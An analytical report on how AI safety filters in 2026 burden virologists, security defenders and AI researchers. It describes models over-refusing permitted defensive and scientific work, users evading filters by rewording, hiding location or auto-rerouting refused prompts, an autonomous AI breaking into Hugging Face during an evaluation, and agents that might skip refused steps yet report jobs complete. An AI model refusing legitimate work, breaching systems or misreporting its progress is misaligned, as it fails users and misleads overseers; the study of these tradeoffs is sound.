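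For a researcher who has automated a chain of analyses, a refusal at any step can end the whole job. Weidener and colleagues cite an earlier test in which three of six leading models refused every task that involved protein-design tools. *BioSecBench-Function* tests how well AI agents can work out what a pathogen's genes and proteins do, which is useful in an outbreak. Opus 5 had the best pass rate, 50.3%, when the researchers excluded refusals, but Grok 4.6 came first with 44.1% when they counted refusals as failures. A public-health laboratory that chose its model by the first measure might have picked one that completed fewer tasks correctly.

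### What researchers report

Scientists' accounts are mostly complaints about OpenAI's filters. Patrick Boyle of American Wetware, a co-author of BioSecBench-Refusal, describes his daily experience using the leading models for bioengineering in May 2026 as "one of frustration". Others have posted in *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a thread on OpenAI's forum.

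One biomedical researcher, apparently in Brazil, left OpenAI's programming agent Codex working overnight before a deadline in August. Codex stopped and showed a notice referring eligible researchers to a vetting scheme. The researcher asked for whatever part of the answer was allowed and received the same notice. A doctoral student in immunology in the United States says the restrictions affect half of their work. Another user could not get a finished manuscript checked for spelling.

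A virologist in Taiwan asked whether the acidity inside cells changes while an enterovirus replicates in them. OpenAI's filter blocked the question, and the virologist suspects that the words "virus" and "replication" triggered it. The block looks like a false positive even under OpenAI's own rules, which allow general explanations, because the virologist did not ask for a laboratory procedure. Few other complaints include enough detail for a reader to judge.

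The other accounts are hard to assess because the posters are anonymous and do not show their full requests. People whose work went smoothly also had little reason to join the thread, so the accounts show how a block can disrupt a day's work but not how many scientists this happens to.

Some posters say they are moving to other AI services. The virologist has had to switch, and a diabetes researcher, tired of the extra checks that GPT-6 Astra runs at every turn, plans to go back to Claude. Claude works for questions about diabetes, but perhaps less well for virology, where Anthropic's filters are also strict.

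### The suspended accounts

A scientist loses more from a suspended account than from a blocked question, because the suspension removes access to the whole service. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes misuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, including five case studies in biology. The biology cases involved the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and none involved Fable 5.

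The five cases concerned research on chikungunya (a mosquito-borne virus), bird flu, orthopoxviruses, and venoms and toxins, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*. In May a scientist asked Claude for help with a grant application to modify the chikungunya virus and study traits such as how easily it spreads and how it escapes the immune system. Anthropic was also concerned about the institution linked to the grant, though The National (2026) reports that the company did not explain why.

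The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that Anthropic withheld these scientists' names, institutions and countries partly because it was uncertain about their aims. It suspended their accounts because they were doing sensitive research and trying to conceal it. One user, in a region where Anthropic offers no service, connected through virtual machines in the United States with an automatically generated account, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*.

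Critics objected in the journal *Science*, according to a summary by Wain-Hobson, who writes weekly essays on risky virology for the group Biosafety Now. Kristian Andersen, a biologist known for studying the origin of the Covid virus, called the work "just basic research". One professor worried that a company can decide a type of research is dangerous and "just shut it down". Gregory Koblentz, who studies biological defence at George Mason University, said the published details were not enough to tell whether the research had any connection to a state weapons programme. He would want to see the scientists' publications, institutions and funding.

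Wain-Hobson replies that the users in all five cases tried to hide their identity and get around the safeguards, which conscientious researchers do not do. This is a serious point, because the checks that Koblentz recommends are impossible if nobody knows who the scientist is. But NBC News, as quoted by Common Dreams, reports that in each case Anthropic suspected a tie to a government or military in a banned country, or found deliberate steps to hide location and identity, or both. Wain-Hobson may therefore be overstating the facts, since some of the five users may have hidden nothing.

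A false location is weak evidence of bad intent, because any scientist in a country that Anthropic does not serve has to hide their location to use Claude, whether they study vaccines or weapons. Disguising the purpose of the research is stronger evidence, although a scientist whose harmless questions keep getting blocked also has a motive to reword them.

Anthropic argues that sophisticated actors exploit the dual-use nature of biology to maintain "plausible deniability". That is probably true, but it means honest scientists cannot clear their names through the content of their requests, because Anthropic would expect a guilty user to have an innocent explanation too. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told WDBO that companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI are in an uncomfortable position when they have to judge such cases.

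The suspensions are weak evidence of the cost of over-designation. Anthropic was entitled to close accounts that evaded its regional limits, whatever the research was for. The suspensions may have affected bystanders, since one platform that relayed requests to Claude served many life scientists, some with military ties and some with civilian ones. It is unclear how much any of them lost. Fox Business reports that in one case the researchers' platform automatically sent prompts to another company's model when Claude rejected them.

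## What do security researchers and defenders lose?

Security staff have less reason than biologists to doubt the designations. AISI's tests and the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 showed that leading models can attack computer networks. Defenders lose mostly through false positives on particular requests. Even when a developer has good reason to class a model as dangerous, its filters may block people protecting a network along with people attacking one.

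### Why defence looks like attack

Much of defensive security involves studying attacks. An analyst who finds a suspicious program on a company's server takes it apart to learn what it does. After a break-in, staff look for persistence mechanisms, which are changes an intruder makes to keep access after a restart. They also scan their own systems for weaknesses, and may run an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) to see whether it works there.

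Attackers do most of these things too, and use the same words for them. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks "how does this persistence mechanism work?" The user may want to remove the mechanism or to build one. Milner and Weinberger, of the security vendor Echo, write in the opinion article *AI defenders are fighting under rules their attackers don't have* that the difference often lies in who gives a command, which system that person controls and what authority they have. A filter that uses only the text of a request doesn't have this information.

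Rewording a request also helps defenders less than it helps scientists, because an analyst who wants a model to analyse malicious code has to include the code. An intrusion log is largely a list of the commands the attacker ran, so anyone who asks a model to interpret the log has to submit those commands, often thousands of them.

### 2,390 prompts from a student competition

In the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Campbell and colleagues, of the AI data company Scale AI, analysed 2,390 conversations, each a single question and answer, in which students had asked a language model for help. Because the competition was sanctioned, the researchers count every refusal as a false positive.

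The study covered Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's open-weight Llama-3.3-70B, all from 2024. Campbell and colleagues searched the answers for set phrases such as "I can't help". They counted three kinds of answer as refusals: a flat no, a deflection such as advice to consult a professional, and generic guidance without usable detail.

| Conversations | Share refused |
|---|---|
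| All | 12.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 6.6% |
| System hardening (tightening settings to make a break-in harder) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

The paper's total of 12.2%, or 291 conversations, includes vague answers as well as outright refusals. In Scale AI's own summary, *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, Campbell (2026) describes all 291 as outright refusals and adds that the share would rise if vague answers were counted. The summary therefore overstates how often the models flatly declined.

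The models' refusal rates are also not strictly comparable. The 2,390 conversations were split among the three models, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which refused three times as often as Llama, may have faced somewhat different questions.

### Are the words to blame?

Campbell and colleagues' main finding is that the models refused prompts more often when they contained terms that attackers commonly use. They listed 11 such terms, including "exploit", "payload" and "shell". The models refused 30.5% of the prompts that contained at least one of these terms and 11.2% of the rest, a ratio of 2.72.

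The researchers sorted the students' prompts into two groups by whether a listed word appeared, and did not pair each prompt with a neutral version of the same question. The paper calls the groups "semantically equivalent", which would mean they asked for the same things in different words. But a student who writes "payload" may also be asking for something riskier than a student who doesn't, and that difference may account for part of the gap.

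The listed words also explain only a small part of the refusals. Going by the published rates, about 118 of the 2,390 prompts contained one, and the models refused about 36 of those. The other 255 or so refusals were of prompts with none of the words. Campbell and colleagues found something similar when they tried to predict which prompts the models would refuse. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, a predictor that used only whether a prompt contained attack terms or a claim of authorisation scored 0.572. One that used an embedding, a numerical summary of the whole prompt's meaning, scored 0.827.

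They conclude that the models react to a prompt's general resemblance to harmful requests more than to single words. Campbell's summary calls vocabulary the strongest signal in the data, which is hard to reconcile with these scores. If a few words caused the refusals, a defender could learn to avoid those words, but an analysis of an attack will resemble an attack however it is worded.

### "I'm on the blue team"

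Some students told the models that they had permission, for instance by mentioning the competition or saying they were on the blue team (the defenders). The models refused 21.8% of these prompts, compared with 11.6% of the others.

Campbell and colleagues also had a language model rewrite the prompts to remove the claim of authorisation but keep the technical request, and the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. In one case, a student had asked for a tool to try default passwords on every web application on a network, to train competitors. Llama declined, but it helped once the rewritten prompt described the purpose as a "challenge" that would improve the user's skills.

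The rewriting is better evidence than the simple comparison because the task stayed roughly the same. It doesn't fully isolate the effect of the claim, though, because models' answers vary, and some refused prompts might have succeeded unchanged on a second attempt. The numbers are also small, since only about one student prompt in twenty contained such a claim. The paper's most striking figure, a 50% refusal rate for prompts that combined a claim of authorisation with an attack term, seems to rest on about ten prompts.

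Campbell and colleagues suggest two explanations. A claim of permission may signal to the model that the request is sensitive, or the model may have learned in training that attackers often make such claims falsely. Learning to distrust these claims would be sensible up to a point, because anyone can type that they are authorised. Milner and Weinberger, who are critical of the filters, agree that developers cannot take such claims at face value. But a claim that anyone can make should barely change a model's estimate of the user, unless attackers make it more often than defenders do. A study in which every user was a defender can't show whether they do. Campbell and colleagues want developers to establish authority through the system the model runs in, where someone can check it, rather than through the prompt.

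Campbell reports that the models seemed somewhat more willing to help when a student conveyed urgency by describing damage that had already happened, but that the advantage disappeared once the prompt contained attack terms or a claim of authorisation.

### How many of the refusals were refusals?

Three of the researchers read 200 of the answers to check the phrase search. They judged 35% to be refusals, while the search had flagged 50%. Campbell and colleagues therefore describe their published rates as upper bounds.

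The total may be more accurate than that suggests, and the individual flags less accurate. The search and the readers agreed on 80% of the 200 answers, which implies that the search wrongly flagged about 35 answers and missed about five refusals. But the search flagged only 12.2% of the full set, which left many more unflagged answers in which it could have missed a refusal. If the same error rates applied there, the missed refusals would roughly cancel out the false flags, so the true total could still be near 12% even though about a third of the flagged answers were not refusals.

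The refusal rates by task are more doubtful. Phrases such as "potentially malicious" and "could be used for" counted as evidence of a refusal. An answer that correctly told a student a file was potentially malicious, or explained what an open port could be used for, would therefore have counted as one. Good answers about malware and system hardening often contain such phrases, and these two tasks had the highest rates. Those rates, 43.8% and 34.3%, are probably too high as a result, though it's hard to say by how much.

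The models' age limits the study further. Developers have replaced all three models, and much of the blocking now happens in safeguard classifiers that sit in front of the model, as the biology tests of 2026 showed. A rate measured on Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a poor guide to how often Fable 5 or GPT-6 Astra will refuse a defender. The study is stronger evidence that models refuse honest defenders, and that an honest explanation may not help, than it is for any particular refusal rate.

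Campbell and colleagues also point out that refusals matter more when an automated agent is working without a person. A student can rephrase a refused question or do the work by hand, but an agent that has to detect an intrusion, analyse the malware and then secure the machine may skip the refused step and might even report the job as complete. If each step of a ten-step job had an independent 12.2% chance of refusal, only about 27% of jobs would finish without a refusal. Refusals aren't independent, because they cluster on similar prompts, so a job made up of harmless-looking steps would have fewer refusals than this and a job full of malware would have more.

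### The logs at Hugging Face

In July 2026 Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets, ran into the same difficulty with much more at stake than in a student competition. An autonomous AI system broke into its systems through a malicious dataset, collected credentials and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says that the company's monitoring, which uses a language model to sort alerts, picked up the intrusion.

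The responders then had to find out what the intruder had done from the log of more than 17,000 events it had left. They wanted AI agents to read the log, reconstruct the order of events, list the credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys. A company in this position needs the answers quickly to know which passwords to replace and which machines to rebuild.

The team first sent the material to leading models through their developers' commercial services. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests, which contained large volumes of real attack commands and exploit code. Hugging Face writes that these safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. With its help, the team finished in hours work that would usually take days.

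In this first account, Hugging Face did not name the models that had refused. On 28 July it published a longer one, a technical timeline that the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) called extremely detailed. According to Fortune (2026), the later report identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work". *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* also names both. The phrase "a large part" suggests that they did some of the analysis before the team gave up on them. Some retellings describe a worse failure, in which a single model refused the whole investigation.

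It is less clear how much time the team lost. Cisco Talos, the threat-research group of the network company Cisco, says the change of model delayed the response, but neither it nor the July disclosure gives a figure. Hugging Face says its analysis allowed it to "match the adversary's speed", so the delay was probably short compared with manual analysis, which it estimates would have taken days instead of hours. A company with no other model to turn to would have lost much more time, because its staff would have had to read the log themselves.

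The refusals also led the team to run GLM-5.2 on Hugging Face's own infrastructure, which it came to value because the log, including the stolen credentials recorded in it, never left the company. Some responders would prefer a local model for that reason alone, and they lose only the time it takes to discover that the filters block their work.

Log analysis was the only task in the table above for which Campbell and colleagues recorded no refusals, yet the hosted models blocked a log from Hugging Face. This is probably because the students' questions about logs contained little attack language, while Hugging Face submitted the intruder's actual commands in bulk. A category such as "log analysis" is therefore a poor guide to whether a filter will block a request.

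### What security staff say about Fable 5

Cisco Talos complains that the newest models, "like Anthropic's Fable", combine stronger cyber capabilities with even tighter guardrails. It argues that a few months earlier, the leading hosted models reasoned so much better than the alternatives that defenders could put up with the refusals. Open-weight models have since closed most of the gap, so defenders who use hosted models still face the restrictions but get less of an advantage.

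Cisco Talos gives no count of refusals to support this complaint, and in a small test by seconds0, Fable 5 answered all 15 exam questions about computer security. A true refusal rate of almost 20% could still produce 15 answers in a row, so the test doesn't show that Fable 5's cyber filter was lenient. It does suggest that the filter, unlike the biology filter, did not react to the subject alone. A student revising for a security exam would have noticed little. The trouble began with the live attack material that professionals handle.

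Anthropic also had a recent reason to be strict. In June, the US government had blocked distribution of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after reports of a jailbreak in Fable's protections against cyber misuse (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). A company in that position has much more to fear from missing an attack than from frustrating an analyst. The incident happened in July, so it isn't evidence about the improved cyber filters of September 2026.

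### Do restrictions hurt defenders more than attackers?

Cisco Talos calls the time that defenders lose to refusals a "safety penalty", and argues that their adversaries don't face it. Campbell and colleagues and Milner and Weinberger make the same argument. If they are right, restrictions meant to protect computer systems could make those systems less safe. The argument holds only if filters delay honest defenders, attackers can manage without the filtered models, defenders can't, and the help defenders lose is worth more than the help attackers are denied.

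The student competition and the Hugging Face case show that filters hinder honest defenders, but not how often this happens with current models.

Attackers can also choose open-weight models that refuse less or have had their safety training removed. Cisco Talos says that state-sponsored groups moved to models on their own machines after developers banned the groups from hosted ones. But these groups had been using the hosted models, presumably because those were better or more convenient, so the bans probably hindered them somewhat. An attacker with less skill or money might not have managed the move at all.

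The Hugging Face break-in is weaker evidence on this point than it first seemed. When the company disclosed the break-in on 16 July, it did not know which model had attacked it, and it supposed that the attacker was using either a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open-weight one. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the incident had happened during an evaluation of its own models, so it was not a case of a criminal who got past the restrictions on a public model. OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' refusals to measure the most they could do, according to *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, a SANS Internet Storm Center commentary for security professionals. The episode shows what leading models can do to a real company when their refusals are reduced, which is a reason to keep refusals on the versions the public uses.

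SANS Internet Storm Center advises some scepticism about OpenAI's account, because a company that describes its model as dangerously powerful is also advertising it. Hugging Face has a commercial interest in its version too, because its business depends on open models. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, has opposed US policies that would restrict them. These interests don't make the blocked logs any less real, but both companies had reasons to publicise the parts of the story that suited them.

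Whether attackers lose much by using an open-weight model depends on how good those models are. Forlini cites a Business Insider report that GLM-5.2 was level with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. That comparison is about general ability, so it doesn't show that GLM-5.2 could break into a network as well as the strongest hosted models can. Its success with the logs doesn't show this either, because explaining commands that an attacker has already run is easier than finding and exploiting an unknown flaw.

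When a good substitute is available, as DeepSeek was for the biology questions it answered, a restriction is less useful but also does less harm to anyone who can switch. The claim that filters favour attackers therefore depends mainly on whether defenders find it harder to switch than attackers do.

Many defenders probably can't switch to another model when one refuses to help. Hugging Face could do so in the middle of an incident because its business is hosting open-weight models, but Cisco Talos says that most organisations lack that skill. A company's rules may also allow only an approved supplier, a limit that attackers don't face. Attackers can set up an unrestricted model weeks in advance, whereas a responder may discover the block only when the intruder is already inside. Delangue told Fortune that in an active incident "you can't have your tools refusing to examine malicious payloads",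 and added that a provider might also flag the responder's account.

These disadvantages are serious, but a company can reduce many of them by preparing. Hugging Face, SANS Internet Storm Center, and Milner and Weinberger all advise defenders to choose and test a model before they need it. A firm that has done so may lose minutes rather than days to a refusal. Developers' schemes for verified security staff could serve the same purpose if the firm enrols before an attack. Defenders would then mostly face an expense they pay in advance, which a bank can afford more easily than a small hospital.

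The last part of the argument, that defenders lose more than attackers are denied, is the least supported. Judging it would require knowing how many attackers give up or do worse because a hosted model refuses them, and the people who argue that filters favour attackers offer no estimate. It also wouldn't follow that developers should drop their filters, because a filter could burden defenders more than the most capable attackers and still be useful against many less capable ones.

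David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote that there was "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue". He has a good case when the task is reading an intruder's log, since the Chinese model GLM-5.2 read it and the hosted models' refusals protected nobody. But the same reasoning doesn't extend to tasks on which the Chinese models are weaker, and some of those may be the attacks that the filters exist to prevent.

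Hugging Face did not go as far as Sacks. It wrote in its disclosure that its experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and it passed its criticism on to the providers. Milner and Weinberger also call the safeguards necessary, and want them to take account of the user, the environment and the authority behind a request. They note that a model that can help a researcher understand an exploit could also help an attacker improve it.

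### What it costs to be ready

Cisco Talos describes several ways for a security team to avoid depending on somebody else's filters. All of them cost something.

A team that runs a model on its own hardware has full control, but the specialised chips may take months to arrive, and the team needs money up front and staff who can operate the system. It can instead rent hardware from a service that runs whatever model the customer chooses and adds no refusals of its own. Dedicated capacity is often scarce, however, and shared services may filter requests again.

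A cheaper arrangement is for the team to keep the hosted model for everyday work and send only refused requests to a smaller, less restricted model that it controls. The team then has two systems to maintain, and they may handle the same request differently. Cisco Talos also suggests that an industry could fund one shared model, though it acknowledges that the idea is speculative. The members would have to agree on safety rules, and they would all need the model at once during an attack on the entire sector.

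Running a model locally adds risks. Milner and Weinberger warn that the operating system, software libraries and other components it depends on may each contain a flaw. A team that installs all of this in a hurry during an attack could introduce a new vulnerability while fixing another. Milner and Weinberger are right about the danger, though they work for a vendor with an interest in the subject.

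Developers also lose the ability to watch for misuse when defenders switch to open-weight models running on their own servers. If over-broad filters lead security teams to rely on unrestricted models, those models will run in more places, some with weak protection against intruders.

The cheapest advice to follow comes from SANS Internet Storm Center, which tells any team whose plans assume a commercial model to test it on real malicious material before an incident. Cisco Talos recommends that security teams record how often their models refuse and use that rate to decide how much to spend on reducing their dependence on any one model. A bank that finds one refusal in a thousand requests may not need a second model, while a malware laboratory that finds one in five probably does.

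## What do AI researchers and firms that build on restricted models lose?

AI researchers and downstream developers can lose more than a count of refusals shows. A provider may silently make an answer worse, or may send some requests to a different model, so an experiment or product changes even though the researchers or developers changed nothing.

### Fable 5's hidden safeguards

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a 319-page safety report. One passage, which Willison quoted on his blog that night, described a safeguard against requests "targeting frontier LLM development", meaning building the most advanced language models. Its examples were systems that prepare and run a model's first and largest stage of training, infrastructure that spreads training over many machines, and AI chip design.

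Unlike the safeguards for biology and cyberattack, this one did not notify the user or hand the request to an Opus model. Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would weaken the answer by altering the prompt, adjusting the model's internal calculations as it ran, or retraining a small set of its parameters. Some accounts, including the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, say Anthropic planned to move users secretly to a weaker model. The original text rules that out. The difference matters to researchers because a log of which model had answered would have shown Fable 5.

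Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The share could be much larger for those organisations. If they sent an average amount of traffic and accounted for all the affected requests, the safeguard would have weakened at least 30% of their answers. They were probably heavier users than average, which would make the true share lower.

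Anthropic explained in its *System Card* (2026) that it worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally risky models without comparable safeguards, though it was uncertain how severe that risk was. Its terms already forbade customers from using Claude to develop competing models, and a filter would stop those most willing to break them. Critics suspected that Anthropic wanted to hold back competitors. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thought both motives might be at work and considered either legitimate. The filter would look much the same in both cases, so its existence doesn't reveal the motive.

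No capability threshold required this restriction. The same report finds that the model underlying Fable 5 does not seem close to replacing Anthropic's research scientists and engineers. That finding is consistent with the restriction, since a model can help a rival without replacing its staff. But because no threshold required the restriction, someone who thinks it unnecessary has no formal designation to dispute.

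### Why hide it, and why stop?

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) gives Anthropic's explanation for hiding the safeguard. When people can see that a request was blocked, they can reword it until it gets through, so the developer needs a filter that also catches the rewordings, and building one takes time. People can't tell when a hidden safeguard has been triggered, so Anthropic could aim it more narrowly and release the model quickly "with very few false positives".

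The reasoning is sound but incomplete, because honest users get no signal either. A researcher whose harmless request triggered the safeguard would not have known to complain, so outsiders could not have checked the claim about false positives. An engineer who sees a block may lose a few minutes trying another model. If the model instead gives her a subtly worse design for a training system, she could lose weeks and might blame her own idea for the failure.

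Anthropic's covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5 drew a backlash within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "appalling" and argued that a model that becomes less intelligent without notice is "categorically misaligned", according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. The newsletter also reports a fear that the limits would stop academics from benchmarking the model or doing AI research in the public interest. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, pointed out that research on cancer or Alzheimer's disease may include AI development.

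Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai wrote that if the policy is meant to slow frontier AI research, the company with the best model should stop using it for that research and let everyone else have it. Restricting only the others lets the leader pull further ahead. This is a strong objection to any claim that the safeguard slows AI development as a whole. It is weaker against Anthropic's stated worry about developers with poorer safeguards, although accepting that worry means accepting Anthropic's view that it is the more careful company.

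The research firm SemiAnalysis said it was "already seeing" Fable 5 filter its work on running models efficiently on graphics chips, according to Futurism's *Anthropic Was So Concerned About Its New Mythos-Based Model's Power*. Running a trained model is not among Anthropic's three examples, so this could be a false positive. But SemiAnalysis should not have been able to see a hidden safeguard, so it may have met one of the visible filters instead.

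Anthropic backed down late on 10 June, a day after the release. It apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and said that users should be able to see what safeguards exist and why. Flagged requests would now fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice. A spokesperson told Goldman that users might see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers. The change is still an improvement for anyone whose work depends on trusting the answers, because they would know when a request had been flagged.

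Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether, which it has not done. Anthropic's guide for programmers, *Refusals and fallback*, still listed the category in November 2026 and warned that benign machine-learning work can trigger it.

### A thousand requests

A visible fallback can still distort an experiment if nobody checks for it. Suppose a laboratory tests whether a longer prompt improves Fable 5's answers by sending 500 tasks with a short prompt and the same 500 with a long one. The long prompt happens to contain wording that tends to trigger the filter, which flags 90 of the long-prompt requests and 10 of the short-prompt ones. Opus 4.8 answers all 100 flagged requests. Assume that Fable 5 solves 80% of the tasks with either prompt, and Opus 4.8 solves 60%.

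- With the short prompt, the score is (490 × 80% + 10 × 60%) / 500 = 79.6%.
- With the long prompt, it is (410 × 80% + 90 × 60%) / 500 = 76.4%.

The long prompt seems to lower performance by 3.2 percentage points, although it has no effect on either model. With 500 tasks per prompt, a careful researcher might attribute that gap to chance. A larger study would reduce the chance error but not the gap, so the laboratory would become more confident of a false conclusion.

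In general, a fallback lowers a score by

*f* × (*a* − *b*)

where *f* is the share of requests that fall back, and *a* and *b* are the success rates that the requested model and its substitute would have on those requests. The loss is small when the filter rarely fires or the substitute is nearly as good. A comparison goes wrong when *f* differs between the things compared, as it does here between the two prompts.

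The same 100 requests also affect Fable 5's overall score, which depends on how the laboratory treats them:

| Treatment of the 100 flagged requests | Fable 5's score |
|---|---|
| Accept Opus 4.8's answers | 78% |
| Count them as failures | 72% |
| Leave them out | 80% |

A rival model that scores 79% would beat Fable 5 in two of these rows and lose in the other. Leaving out the flagged requests gives Fable 5's true score only because the example assumes that flagged tasks are no harder than the rest. If Fable 5 would have solved only 60 of them, its true score would be 78%, and the laboratory would overstate it by two points. For customers who cannot avoid the filter, 78% or 72% is the more useful number because it measures the service they will get.

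*Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (2026) ran identical prompts through three configurations of Claude and found that a safety classifier can determine a leading model's benchmark score. Even when Fable 5 could fall back to an Opus model, 4% of the test's cells came back empty, mostly because the Opus model also refused. Combining Fable 5's own answers with the Opus answers on refused items predicted the fallback configuration's score almost exactly (0.91 against 0.92), so a lab that keeps both sets of answers can estimate how the fallback affected the score.

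Claude Opus 5 was worse. It refused all 27 pilot questions of one type, even when told they belonged to a benchmark, so the study could not measure it.

### Which records would reveal it?

Researchers can detect visible fallbacks to another model, but only if they save the right information. By default, Anthropic's API blocks the request and returns a reason instead of switching models. If the customer has turned on fallback, the response names the model that answered and marks where the switch happened.

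A laboratory that counts only markers will undercount the weaker model's answers. After a fallback, Anthropic may send later requests in the same conversation straight to the weaker model for about an hour, to avoid paying for an attempt that would probably fail again. The responses carry no marker because no model declined the requests, so the laboratory has to check the model name on every response.

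Testing software can hide refusals too. UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, part of the manual for the institute's evaluation tool Inspect, explains that a refused task typically scores zero, which is "indistinguishable from a genuine failure". Inspect can be set to stop with an error when a model refuses, and it logs which model gave each answer. A sound record would include the model requested, the model that answered, why the answer ended and the date. Running the substitute alone on every task would supply the *b* in the formula.

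None of this would have exposed June's hidden safeguard, since the log would have shown Fable 5 throughout. A researcher could have repeated a fixed set of tasks and watched for a drop in performance, but answers vary anyway. In the benchmark study, Fable 5 gave the same answer only 86% of the time when it received the same 898 prompts again a few hours later. Current Claude models reject the setting that controls randomness, and the researchers could not tell whether chance or an unannounced update had caused the changes.

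The reproducibility problem has causes other than safeguards. *Chasing Shadows* (2025), a review of research on language models and security, found that 53 of 72 papers described their models too vaguely for anyone to identify the exact version. Providers also often update a model without changing its name. Fallbacks add another source of variation.

OpenAI's rerouting of suspicious GPT-5.3-Codex requests had a similar gap. When it began in February 2026, only a test version of the company's command-line tool could notify users that their requests had been rerouted. OpenAI promised to add notices to its other products within days. Meanwhile, programmers who used the company's interface could check their request logs, but other users had no easy way to tell.

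### Researchers who test models for danger

Researchers who study how models misbehave run tests that may look like misuse. For example, a researcher may ask to see a model's written reasoning in full to check whether it matches what the model does. Anthropic's classifiers can block such a request as an attempt to extract the reasoning, and the company recommends no substitute model for that category. The researcher can get a summary, but it is less useful for checking whether the model has left something out.

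Anthropic's reason for the rule is that competitors can train their own models on the reasoning of a better one. It invites outside evaluators, including METR and AISI, to test its models, in some cases before it has trained them to refuse harmful requests. Other researchers have to work with the public version.

Refusals also cost money. Anthropic charges for requests that it refuses before producing any output if it classes them as biology, frontier AI development or the extraction of reasoning. The charge is meant to discourage large-scale attempts to get around the safeguards, and Anthropic says it has few false positives in these categories. But it doesn't count refusals of honest questions within a classifier's intended scope as false positives. A virologist who asks such a question pays for the refusal, as does a researcher who sends thousands of prompts to test how well the filter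 works.

OpenAI warned that it might temporarily revoke a customer's access to GPT-5.3-Codex if suspicious cybersecurity traffic passed set limits, according to a notice that a user quoted in the OpenAI forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*. Restricting a whole account stops harmless work along with the flagged request. OpenAI said it planned to check individual requests instead in most cases.

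The best-known proposal to protect such researchers is *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, published in March 2024 by Shayne Longpre and colleagues. It argues that fear of lawsuits and suspended accounts was discouraging independent safety research, and it asks developers for two commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue researchers who test its models in good faith and follow rules on disclosure. Under a technical one, it would protect their accounts from suspension. Someone would have to decide who counts as a researcher, because attackers would claim to be researchers too. Longpre and colleagues wanted that decision made at least partly outside the company whose model is being tested.

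Developers' current access schemes solve only part of the problem. OpenAI lets security professionals regain access by verifying their identity, and companies can apply for whole teams, but participants must still follow its usage policies and terms. A safe harbour would protect researchers who break those terms while testing in good faith. Verified access also lets the developer choose who may examine its product.

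### What can a firm do about it?

A company might test an assistant for laboratory managers on one model and promise customers a certain quality. If the filter flags a customer's question, the customer gets either no answer or an answer from a model the company may never have tested. *Claude Fable 5.1*, a guide from Amazon Web Services, says refusal rates are "materially higher" than on earlier Claude models and advises customers to treat a refusal as one of the main outcomes to plan for.

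Many firms could miss refusals at first, because a refusal arrives as a normal, successful response and software that watches for errors doesn't register it. If an AI agent calls other agents, each one needs its own fallback model, because the setting doesn't carry over. If the fallback model is overloaded, the customer still gets the refusal. In biology and the other categories where refusals are billed, the firm pays for the refused attempt as well as the fallback model's answer.

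A firm whose customers rarely trigger the filter can reasonably accept it. The firm can choose a substitute model, test its product on that model, and tell customers when the substitute has answered. Anthropic's *Fallback credit* limits the choice of substitute for Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, so a firm that wants to use another company's model has to build the switch itself.

Using a second supplier costs more, because the firm has to adapt and test its product on two models, and continue to as both change. A second supplier helps most where providers' filters differ, and they differed widely in the protein-design tests. It also protects the firm if a model becomes unavailable, as Fable 5 did for 18 days in June.

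A firm whose product constantly triggers the filter, such as a tool for virologists, may do better with a different main model. Switching to a less restrictive hosted model is easiest, though its provider can change the filters in the next version. With an open-weight model, the firm can keep a fixed copy that nobody else can alter or withdraw, but it must pay for the hardware and handle misuse itself. If it retrains the model, it may also take on legal duties.

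## Who is left out when the strongest models go only to vetted users?

A user whose work keeps triggering a filter can ask the provider to loosen it. Anthropic and OpenAI both run trusted access programmes, which give vetted users a model with fewer restrictions. Because the provider knows who these users are, the programmes could help many of the virologists and incident responders whom the filters now block, but only if they are admitted.

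### From application to withdrawal

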